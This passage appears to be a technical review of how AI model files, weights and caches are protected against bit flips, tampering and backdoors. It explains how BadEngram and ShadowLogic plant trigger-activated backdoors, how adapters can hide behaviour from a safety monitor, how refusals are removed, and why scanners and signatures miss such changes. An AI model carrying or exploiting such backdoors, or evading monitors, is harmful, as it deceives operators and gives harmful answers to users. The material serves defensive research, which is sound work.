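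A cryptographic hash or keyed tag can catch both wrong repairs and forgeries if the software checks it after the repair. When dm-verity reconstructs a damaged disk block, it compares the result with the block's original hash, and the Linux kernel documentation calls this combination of repair and hash checking "essential". Crossfire also rehashes a layer after repairing it. SANAI's decoder has no final check, though an operator could add one by storing a separate hash of the protected bits.

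Repair also depends on having the right key. When Rahaman and colleagues used a wrong key on an undamaged ResNet-18, its accuracy on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, fell from 76.1% to 67.3%. The decoder read meaningless parity and changed correct weights.

### Rebuilding weights from stored results

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) keeps the repair information outside the weights. After each prompt, before releasing the answer, the software runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the resulting numbers in the final layer with a stored copy. With a test input of 200 tokens, this caught between 91% and 99.8% of single-bit flips, depending on the model, and added 1% to 7.7% to the running time. Most of the flips it missed were in low-order bits and had no measurable effect on perplexity.

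The software repairs a weight by solving an equation. Suppose a layer contains weights a and b, and the operator has stored the result 3a + 5b = 31. If a is damaged and b is known to be 2, then a = (31 − 10)/3 = 7. The software treats the weights' bits as whole numbers, which avoids rounding and restores the exact value. It can rebuild up to 50 damaged weights per layer this way. It then runs the user's prompt again.

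LM-Fix's stored results take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, whereas SANAI needs no extra space. In return, LM-Fix leaves the original weights unchanged, and its repairs were more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. But an attacker who can alter the stored results can make the software restore the wrong weights.

### Discarding and recomputing a cache block

Data that the model can easily recompute doesn't need to be repaired. One example is the KV cache, which vLLM keeps in GPU memory. If many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot, vLLM processes that text once and shares the cached blocks among those requests. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* examined what happens when a bit in a shared block flips.

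The researchers simulated single-bit flips in Qwen3-8B's cache in 2,400 trials. Flips at 13 of the 16 bit positions in a cached number often changed the model's answers but almost always left them coherent. In one case, the model gave "Hydrogen" and "Oxygen" as examples of atoms instead of "Hydrogen" and "Helium". The damage affected only requests that used the corrupted block, but it didn't fade over the next 100 requests. An operator could therefore overlook the fault while it kept altering answers.

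The proposed check, published in April 2026, adds about 100 lines of code to vLLM:

1. Once a block is complete, vLLM computes its SHA-256 digest and stores it with the block's records in the main processor's memory.
2. Whenever a new request is about to reuse the block, vLLM hashes it again and compares the digests.
3. If they differ, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it from the original text and the model's weights.

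A plain hash is enough here because the attacker can flip bits in the GPU's memory but can't change the digest stored elsewhere. SILK is designed for an attacker who controls all memory outside the chip, so its caches need keyed checks. The researchers consider SHA-256 stronger than necessary, since a few flipped bits are very unlikely to leave the digest unchanged by chance, and suggest faster hash functions. Their suggestion is reasonable for accidental flips, but an attacker who can choose several bits may find a combination that a non-cryptographic hash misses.

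The check caught all 120 flips in the tests and raised no false alarms in 3,000 normal requests. vLLM produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference the researchers attribute to measurement noise.

The overhead will probably be higher on busy servers. The test machine handled one request at a time, and its CPU and GPU shared the same memory. A server with a separate GPU has to copy each block, about 2.25 MiB, to the CPU for hashing. The shared text in the test was also short, about 100 tokens, or six reusable blocks. A shared text of 32,000 tokens would fill 2,000 blocks, about 4.7 GB. At the CPU speeds given earlier for SHA-256, 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, hashing them would take 1.7 to 3.4 seconds for every request. Hashing on the GPU, as Sentry does for weights, would avoid most of this delay.

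GPU hashing would also narrow the time-of-check gap. At present, a bit can flip after vLLM checks a block but before the GPU reads it. Requests already using the block would then get altered data, but the next check would catch the flip, limiting the damage to one batch of requests. Another request can also reuse a new block in the brief period before vLLM stores its digest.

A recomputed block may differ slightly from the original because of rounding on the GPU, so vLLM has to store a new digest for it. Recomputation also requires intact weights. If they are corrupted, vLLM will compute a wrong block, hash it and accept it every time.

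The vLLM maintainers declined the patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet used Rowhammer to corrupt a chosen shared block on a real server, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. But memory faults can cause the same damage without an attacker, and an optional check would let operators decide whether to accept the extra work.

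In *Composable CXL Memory as a Kubernetes-Native Shared Memory for LLM Serving*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the storage company Seagate built a similar check into a cache shared by several servers. A server reuses a cached block only if its 32-bit checksum matches, and otherwise recomputes the block. The researchers found no mismatches in about 1.2 TB of writes. A mismatch would delay the answer, because reusing the cache made the first token arrive 5.5 to 36.6 times sooner than recomputing it. The checksum has no key and is in the same shared memory as the data, so it protects only against accidental corruption.

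### What stopping, repairing and recomputing depend on

| Response | What has to be trustworthy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The check and its reference value | No service until a clean copy is running |
| Repairing | The check, the repair information and any key, with the damage within the repair method's limit | Extra computation, plus changed weights or extra storage |
| Recomputing | The check, the original input, the weights and the machine doing the work | A slower answer |

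Stopping the service has the fewest requirements, but restarting it requires a clean copy of the weights. Repair keeps a model available when that copy is hard to download, for example on a small device with a poor network connection. Recomputing works only for data such as caches, because recomputing the weights would mean repeating the training.

An operator can combine the three by having the server discard and recompute a bad cache block, repair a damaged weight and check the result against a hash, and stop only if that check fails. An attacker who keeps flipping bits could still slow the service down, but a single flip would no longer shut it down. The software should also report each repair, because otherwise the operator may not notice an attack until the damage exceeds what the code can correct. LM-Fix, by Tahmasivand and colleagues, alerts an administrator when flips keep recurring.

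## Harmful models that pass an integrity check in the BadEngram and ShadowLogic studies

Stopping, repairing and recomputing all aim to keep a model in the state that someone approved when they made its token. These methods don't help if the approved state was already harmful, or if the token didn't cover the part that an attacker changed. Two studies demonstrate these problems with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

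### Six altered tensors in a model with 176 billion weights

*BadEngram* examines a recent kind of language model that stores some of what it has learned in a large lookup table. Short sequences of tokens in the prompt determine which entries the model retrieves, and a much smaller set of fusion weights determines how those entries affect the answer. One such model is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, which has about 51 billion of its 176 billion weights in the table.

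The researchers altered only the fusion weights, which fill six tensors (arrays of numbers) and make up 0.019% of the model. They made one altered copy for each of two sets of harmful requests. When the prompt contained a secret phrase, the copies gave harmful answers to 47.8% and 64% of the requests. Without the phrase, the figures were 0.9% and zero, no worse than the original model's 1.7% and zero. One altered copy answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

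To detect such changes, the researchers wrote a verifier that checks the files against a signed manifest before the model loads. As with the OpenSSF format, the verifier rejects the model if any file is missing, added or altered. The manifest also covers any lookup table that the publisher distributes separately and ties it to one approved version of the model.

The verifier accepted the clean production checkpoint. After the attack, it rejected the checkpoint and flagged exactly the six altered tensors. Identifying them requires a separate digest for each tensor, because one file holds many tensors and a digest of the whole file can't show which ones changed. The researchers also hashed the stored bytes of every tensor in the clean and altered models and found the same six differences.

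### Why checking the lookup table isn't enough

The attack left the conventional part of the model and all 51 billion entries in the new memory system's lookup table unchanged. Together these hold 99.98% of the weights, and the attack changed only the remaining 0.02%. An operator who hashed the table, the conventional part, or both would have found matching digests and missed the change.

Operators may be tempted to leave the memory system out of the check. Some designs keep the table in a separate file, and *BadEngram* points out that companies often store such files where many programs can write to them, because they expect to update the table regularly. Each update changes the digest, so the company has to either sign a new manifest or exempt the table. Signing automatically requires keeping a key on a connected machine.

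Approving each part separately is also risky. In a small test model with 14 million weights, the researchers altered both the table and the fusion weights, and the backdoor worked on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger. They then combined each altered part with the clean version of the other:

| Table | Fusion weights | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | Altered | 96.6% |
| Altered | Clean | 0.85% |
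| Clean | Altered | 0.10% |

Testing either part with a clean counterpart would have revealed almost no sign of the backdoor, so the manifest has to specify which combination of parts is approved.

### Matching weights and an altered computation graph

*ShadowLogic* put the hidden behaviour in the computation graph, the list of operations the model performs. The researchers modified Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B in ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs. Before the change, neither model complied with any of the harmful test requests. Afterwards, a trigger phrase made them comply with 62% and 70% of the requests. Answers took about 1.2% longer, which an operator would be unlikely to notice.

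The original weights did not change, so their hashes still matched. The researchers therefore recommend hashing or signing the full graph, including the order of its operations. They also propose a public registry of graph hashes for trusted models, and automatic comparisons that show which parts of a graph have changed since the last release.

A registry would work only for identical copies of a graph. Companies often run a model through an optimiser, which rearranges the graph to make it faster and so changes its hash. The optimiser can also introduce faults. *ShadowLogic* cites a test of more than 500 models in which nearly 30% of the image-classification and similar networks changed in accuracy after optimisation. An operator who optimises a verified graph should test the result, and would then need to record its new hash.

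| What the operator hashes | Detects the BadEngram change | Detects the ShadowLogic change |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table only | No | No, these models have no such table |
| Weights outside the memory system | No | No |
| All original weights | Yes | No |
| Every model file, including the graph | Yes | Yes |

A token protects only what it covers, however strong the hash function is. A complete manifest has to include:

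- all the weights, with their scale factors, lookup tables and fusion weights;
- any adapters, small sets of extra weights that someone adds to a finished model;
- the computation graph, or the code that defines it;
- the tokenizer;
- the configuration, including the prompt template, where the *BadEngram* researchers had hidden a backdoor in an earlier study;
- the model's version and the exact parts that belong to it.

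The software also has to reject files that aren't listed in the manifest. Caches don't exist until the model runs, so the manifest can't include them, and they need a check during inference. The program that runs the model also affects the answers, and operators can verify it with a separate signature or an attestation.

### From a valid token to a safe model

People may be tempted to reason that a model is safe because its token is valid. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

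1. The token covers everything that affects the model's output.
2. The computer runs the same bytes that it checked.
3. Nobody but the publisher could have made the token.
4. The model was safe when the publisher made the token.

If all four are true, the running model is safe, at least in the sense in which the publisher's copy was. But a successful check supports them very unevenly:

| Premise | What can make it false | What can support it |
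|---|---|---|
| The token covers everything | The operator hashes only the weights | A complete manifest |
| The computer runs what it checked | Someone changes the model after verification | Checks on each read and in memory |
| Only the publisher could have made the token | An attacker controls the signing key or the build process | Protected keys and public signing logs |
| The model was safe when signed | The publisher signs a model with a backdoor | Evidence about the model's behaviour |

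*BadEngram* lists the last three failures as cases its verifier can't catch. The risk to the signing process is realistic because, in the study's attack scenario, someone replaces the files on a model site or mirror and signs them again. The verifier stops that attacker only if users require the original publisher's key.

The first three premises establish only that the user has the exact model the publisher signed. If the publisher had signed the altered Qwen model, the manifest would be complete, the key genuine and the bytes unchanged, so the verifier would accept a model that gives harmful answers on command. The premise that the model was safe when signed would be false, and a signature cannot establish that premise because the signing procedure works the same way for any file.

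An honest publisher could also sign a backdoored model without knowing it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that an attacker can plant a backdoor by putting poisoned text on websites from which a company later collects training data.

Tokens make it easier to share evidence about a model's behaviour. If a laboratory tests a model and publishes the digest with its results, anyone whose copy has the same digest knows that the results apply to it. Somebody still has to test the model, and ordinary questions rarely reveal a backdoor.

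### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on their finding that a language model tends to memorise the training examples that planted its backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens the user's turn and collects 510 continuations with different settings. A model with a backdoor often reproduces training examples that contain the trigger.
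2. It searches these outputs for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger largely separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates strongly changes the model's answers.

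The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

| Type of model | Models tested | Models the scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoor that produces insecure program code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

These are good results for a method that starts with so little information. But the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed scored close to zero, so the user would have had no reason to look further. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Even a 1% rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms across the 3.3 million public models on Hugging Face.

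Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs access to the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss other kinds of trigger, including those companies insert to identify their own models, and Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. The tests covered only fixed trigger phrases and models with up to 14 billion weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore anything but the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless. A backdoor in the graph, like ShadowLogic's, doesn't come from training examples, so the model would have none to reproduce.

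### Other ways to look for hidden behaviour

Some backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. When they tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the backdoor's training examples.

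Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, which teaches it the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the response to the trigger. They then give both models a wide range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference on prompts with the trigger was 204 standard deviations above that on ordinary prompts. For a backdoor that required two conditions at once, it was only 7 standard deviations above.

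The ranking gives a person something to investigate, but it isn't conclusive. It depends on having a suitable clean model and some test prompts close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. A defender whose collection lacked them would probably learn less from the ranking.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) combined several methods, including searches for triggers and comparisons of weights, into one scanner. The scanner labelled four of five altered models "backdoored", but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". An investigator could use it to decide which models to examine first, but a company that accepted only models with a clean result would have rejected all 22.

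The evidence is better for some narrower tasks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's activations to detect that it was about to misbehave. Given one harmful and one harmless case, the classifiers ranked the harmful one higher more than 99% of the time. The paper also reports that one specialised form of training helped remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. However, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the results may not hold against an attacker who tries to evade these methods.

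Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the hidden behaviour was and tried to work out which kind of situation triggered it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't fully solve the problem if certain cryptographic assumptions are correct. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as a different last digit in the loan amount.

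If the bank can only send queries, the company can put a backdoor in any model so that no efficient test finds even one input where the model's output differs from the original's. The proof uses digital signatures, so only someone with the secret key can construct an input that triggers the backdoor.

For some simple models, the backdoor stays hidden even from a bank that can read all the weights and the training data. One such model turns an input x into many features of the form:

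φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

It then multiplies each feature by a trained weight, adds the results, and approves the loan if the sum is positive. Honest training software chooses the numbers in g at random. A dishonest company picks a secret change k and chooses each g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application then moves every cosine by half a turn:

cos(2π(g · (x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b))

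For example, if the part in the outer brackets is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. Adding one half makes it 0.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

The bank can see every g, but it doesn't know k. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can tell these numbers from honestly generated random ones, provided that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. Cryptographers believe it is, because an efficient solution would also solve difficult problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar result for networks with one hidden layer rests on a different assumption.

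In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with ordinary scientific software. In a model with 64 inputs and 1,200 features, the correct secret change reversed 99.8% of decisions, while a random change reversed 49%, about what chance would produce. Six statistical tests found no significant difference between the altered model and a clean one.

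This shows that the method is practical to build, but not that it is undetectable at that size. The proof applies as the numbers of inputs and features grow, and Collins and colleagues say the sizes they used may be too small for the underlying problem to be hard. They used standard tests but didn't try an opponent who adapts each query to the previous answers.

The 2022 proof also doesn't directly cover today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof requires a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, and nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of a trained language model's weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this work to networks with many layers. The theory therefore rules out a general guarantee that reading the weights will reveal every backdoor, but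 it doesn't show that every scanner must fail on a model like Qwen.

A signed manifest would expose even an undetectable backdoor if someone added it after the publisher signed the model. If the backdoor was there from the start of training, no clean original exists, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training itself. The bank could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them, although this is much harder when the company also designs the training method.

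### Proving one property without searching for backdoors

*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) examines adapters in a setting where the operator's safety monitor watches only some of a model's internal signals. In GPT-2, a small model, one kind of monitor misses 640 of the 768 independent directions in which those signals can vary. An adapter could hide a harmful instruction in the unwatched directions. But benign adapters use those directions too, and none of the statistics Dahlem and Vieira tried could separate benign adapters from malicious ones.

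They therefore have the publisher build an adapter that can't read those directions. If M stands for the monitor and A for the part of the adapter that reads the signals, the publisher chooses A so that:

A = CM

If the monitor can't see a signal x, then Mx = 0, so Ax = C(Mx) = 0 and the adapter can't react to x. The publisher produces a cryptographic proof that A has the form CM, without revealing A. The proof is about 6 KB, and a user can check it in less than half a second.

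Unlike a hash, such a proof establishes something about how the adapter works as well as which adapter it is. But Dahlem and Vieira stress that it doesn't show that the adapter behaves safely. The adapter can still respond harmfully to signals the monitor does see, and the operator has to recognise them.

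## Telling permitted changes from forbidden ones in fine-tuned models

An integrity check can also fail by rejecting a change that the operator wanted. Companies fine-tune models (train them further for a particular task), quantize them to save memory, and convert them to other file formats, and each of these changes the hash.

Dividing the five weights from the earlier example (72, 101, 108, 108 and 111) by 8 and rounding compresses them to 4 bits, giving 9, 13, 14, 14 and 14. With a new scale factor of 0.08, the first two represent 0.72 and 1.04. For the request that the original model refused, the sum is 0.72 − 1.04 = −0.32, so the compressed model refuses too. The attacker's bit flip changed only one weight, yet it made the model comply. Each change produces a completely different digest, and nobody can tell from it how many weights changed, by how much or why.

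Converting a model file to another format can change its hash even when every weight keeps its value, because the new format arranges the data differently. Correcting a description inside the file also changes the hash. *llama-gguf-hash*, a tool for the GGUF format that many people use to run models on their own computers, therefore hashes only the weights, both tensor by tensor and for the whole model, so editing the description doesn't change the digest. But GGUF files also store the prompt template outside the weights, so altering the template, as in the Hugging Face malware campaign, would not change the digest either. The tool also defaults to a non-cryptographic 64-bit hash, so its SHA-256 option is the better choice for anyone worried about attackers.

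### A new signature for each version

The usual remedy is to issue a new token for the changed model. CoSAI says producers must sign every model they derive from another, whether by retraining, fine-tuning, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) or quantization. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a producer, so it should verify the original's signature before starting and sign the result. The same applies to a model site that converts uploads to another format.

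Signing a model takes little effort, and the training software can do it automatically, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes. It takes more work to decide whether each new version should be signed and to tell every user which version to expect.

Users also have more signers to judge. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced 146 derivatives of a single IBM Granite model, many of them by independent developers. IBM's signature on the original doesn't cover any of these. A derivative's own signature identifies who made it but doesn't show what they changed, so a developer who claims to have only fine-tuned the model for customer service could have made other changes too.

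### Three limits on a change

In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) propose a way to check part of such a claim. A trusted provider publishes a base model, and someone else fine-tunes it. The fine-tuner then proves that the new weights differ from the old ones only within a limit set by the verifier, such as a regulator or customer.

Anyone who can read both models can subtract one from the other to see what changed. The proof is for when the weights are secret. The provider and the fine-tuner each publish a commitment, a value that fixes the weights as a hash does but also hides them. The proof refers to these two commitments.

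For one layer, write W₀ for the original table of weights, W* for the new one and Δ = W* − W₀ for the difference. The verifier can set one of three limits:

- **Size:** the norm of Δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ε.
- **Rank:** Δ is the sum of at most r tables, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row.
- **Sparsity:** at most k entries of Δ differ from zero.

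The rank limit suits LoRA, a common and cheap method of fine-tuning that trains only a low-rank update. Multiplying the column (1, 2, −1) by the row (0.1, 0, 0.2) gives a rank-1 update:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Row 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Row 3 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

The update's norm is √0.30 ≈ 0.55, and six of its entries are nonzero. If the fine-tuner also adds 0.1 to the middle entry, the norm rises only to 0.56, but the rank rises to 2. Multiplying the original update by 1,000 increases the norm to about 548 but leaves the rank at 1, so a rank limit alone does not limit the update's size.

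To prove the rank, the fine-tuner turns the table into a polynomial, with one variable for the rows and another for the columns. A rank-1 table then splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = (1 + 2x − x²)(0.1 + 0.2y²)

The verifier picks a random point after the fine-tuner has committed to P and both factors. At x = 2 and y = 3, the factors are 1 and 1.9, and their product equals P, which is also 1.9, so the check passes. With the extra 0.1 in the middle, P would be 2.5 and the check would fail. The real scheme works with 256-bit whole numbers, and for a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a false claim passes with probability below 2^−243.

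The exact check could cause trouble when a fine-tuner merges a LoRA update into 16-bit weights, because rounding slightly alters many entries and the exact difference may no longer have low rank. Shang and colleagues report an "effective" rank, which ignores tiny components, of 8 for the layers they trained, but they don't explain how the exact check would treat the rounding.

### Proof sizes and times

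For one layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, Shang and colleagues measured:

| Limit | Proof size | Time to check | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19.2 s |
| Rank 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 28.6 s |
| 100 changed weights | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49.4 s |

Proof size and checking time stayed about the same as layers grew from 1,024 to 8,192 weights wide, but proving time roughly quadrupled with each doubling of the width. A general-purpose proof of the size limit was only 192 bytes long but took about 11 hours to produce for this layer.

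They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, using LoRA at rank 8. They applied the rank limit to 48 tables in the attention layers and the other limits elsewhere. A user could receive three kinds of evidence about the result:

| Evidence | Size | What it reveals about the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the new model | 32 bytes | Nothing about its size or form |
| Fine-Tuning Integrity proof | 1.7 MB | That each part stays within its limit |
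| Full difference | 216 MB | Every changed weight |

The GPT-2 proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. These times come from a prototype that only simulates the polynomial commitments, so a finished system could be considerably slower.

In tests with deliberate violations, the system rejected all 500 rank-16 updates declared as rank 8 and all 500 updates that changed 500 weights instead of 100. It also rejected 498 of 500 updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit.

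The reported 99.6% detection rate for updates 1.5 times the size limit doesn't fit the method as described. The size check gives every entry of Δ a random plus or minus sign, adds them up, and repeats this 40 times. It rejects the update if any sum exceeds a threshold, which the paper's formula sets at about 4.4ε. For an update of that size, a single sum exceeds the threshold about once in 300 tries, so 40 sums would catch only about 13% of such updates. The check would catch 99% of updates only at about 2.7 times the limit. The security proof has a related gap, because it needs a lower bound on the chance of a large sum but uses an upper one. Both problems should be resolved before anyone relies on the size limit.

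### Small and low-rank changes that alter behaviour

Even a perfect proof that a change stays within these limits wouldn't show that the change is safe. Guo and colleagues ruined Qwen3-8B by flipping one bit, which alters only one weight and so meets the strictest possible sparsity limit. A backdoor in the computation graph, like ShadowLogic's, changes no weights, so Δ remains zero.

Low rank is no better as a sign of safety. People publish copies of open models altered so that they no longer tend to refuse harmful requests, often labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measured one such copy of a Qwen3 model and found that practically all of the change in the layers examined had rank 1, so a policy that allowed rank-8 updates would accept the copy.

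Training data matter as well. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on programming answers with hidden security flaws, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. After training with low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, gave 0.3% on the same data. The update that would have passed a rank limit produced more misaligned answers. But full fine-tuning isn't reliably safer, since it produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time when the data were bad medical advice. The results cover one model family, and some rest on a single training run.

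Quantization gives a cleaner test of whether size predicts harm, because researchers can compare the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, did this with small chat models. In one test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. In the other, the model received a prompt designed to get around its refusals and wrote the whole answer. The table shows how many percentage points more or less often the 4-bit copies complied than the originals:

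| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model writes the whole answer | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 were statistically significant. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors of the two affected models, or replaced them with random ones of equal size. Individual versions shifted the results by several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the shift. The effect therefore depended on the particular pattern of errors. A 4-bit format from another program, llama.cpp, shifted neither model.

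These findings are a problem for proposals that judge a quantized copy by the size of its errors. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard that expired in October, describes a signed record linking a quantized model to its source. The record lists the largest and average error in each layer, and the draft says software should reject copies whose errors are too high. The link to the source is useful, and an unusually large error may reveal tampering. But errors within the limit can still make a copy refuse more or less often than its source.

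Kaya concludes that each quantized version needs to be compared with its original. The comparison should use overall rates, because even 8-bit copies, whose rates didn't shift significantly, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts.

Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits how the weights change and not how the model behaves. In theory, a size limit does bound the change in output:

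‖f(x; W*) − f(x; W₀)‖ ≤ Lε

L is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the weights change. They note that the bound can be conservative. If L is large, the bound allows almost any answer.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead describes a proof that the new weights came from a public starting model through an approved training program, using only data from a collection the trainer had committed to. The proof would rule out weights edited by hand, but not harm caused by the approved data, so someone still has to examine the collection.

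### Scoring whether a model has lost its refusals

Hurtado's audit looks for one particular forbidden change, the removal of refusals, and tries to ignore harmless ones. It compares a suspect model with a trusted reference copy of the original, using two measurements:

- **Activation gap:** how differently the model's activations respond to harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the same figure for the reference. It is near 1 if the refusal mechanism is intact and falls towards 0 as someone removes it.
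- **Weight energy:** the share of the squared change in the weights that its strongest rank-1 component accounts for. It is exactly 1 for the rank-1 update in the earlier example.

The activation gap is more specific to refusal but misses some methods of removing refusal. The weight energy catches those methods but also reacts to harmless low-rank changes and even to training that makes a model refuse more. The audit puts both on a common scale and adds them.

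Hurtado collected a registry of 273 checkpoints but had enough computing power to fully process only 71. The main result comes from 94 checkpoints, 57 without working refusals and 37 with harmless changes. The AUROC was 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen checkpoint without working refusals scores higher than a randomly chosen one with harmless changes 95% of the time.

A real audit also needs a cut-off. With the cut-off chosen on the same 94 checkpoints, the audit found 53 of the 57 altered models and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless ones. On model families not used to choose the cut-off, it found 90% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 10 in every 1,000 models uploaded to a site had lost their refusals, the audit would flag about 9 of them and about 109 harmless models. Hurtado therefore recommends reviewing flagged models manually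 instead of rejecting them automatically.

The harmless group contained no quantized models, so the false-alarm rate for quantization, one of the most common permitted changes, is unknown. The audit also tests only for refusal, so it could miss a backdoor in a model that still refuses harmful requests.

An attacker can defeat the audit by getting the auditor to use a reference copy that isn't genuine, which makes the comparison worthless. A better score can't solve this problem. The auditor needs a reference whose hash the original publisher has signed, and must not accept one the uploader suggests. An attacker who controls the weights and knows how the audit works can also train a model to evade it, as Hurtado demonstrated on one small model.

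### Common origin and the Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, assesses whether two models have a common origin. It first compares their structure. If that comparison is inconclusive, it computes five measures from the weights, including how the vectors for different tokens relate to each other and how closely the weights in corresponding layers match. It combines these measures into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as evidence of a common origin.

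Cisco tested the method on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related, and it misjudged four. It recognised all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantized copies. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4. A high score therefore supports a claim like "this is a quantized Llama", which a hash can't support. But a copy altered to remove its refusals is also a genuine descendant, so it should score highly too.

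The Cisco Model Provenance Constitution, which defines when models count as related, treats unclear cases as unrelated because a false match could lead to an unfounded accusation of breaking a licence. An integrity check should instead refuse to run any file it can't verify.

### Exact tokens and graded judgements together

| Method | What a good result supports | Errors in tests | What it depends on |
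|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | These are the approved bytes | Practically none | A genuine digest or public key |
| Fine-Tuning Integrity | The change is within a declared limit | 2 of 500 oversized changes accepted | A genuine commitment to the base model |
| Refusal audit | The model probably still refuses | 10% missed and 11% false alarms on new families | A genuine reference copy |
| Model Provenance Kit | The models probably share an origin | 4 of 111 pairs | A correctly identified model to compare |

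A server can act on a hash automatically, since a mismatch always means that something changed. The three other methods tolerate some changes, which makes them useful for fine-tuned models but also lets an attacker make changes within the tolerance. They also need a trusted starting point, and a signed hash is the simplest way to provide one.

A company can use the graded methods once per version, before signing it. It would verify the original's signature, make its changes, compare the new model's behaviour with the original's, and investigate any warning from an audit. If the reviewers approve the result, the company signs that exact file. Its servers then need only the exact check, and they reject any later change, however small, until someone has reviewed and signed it.
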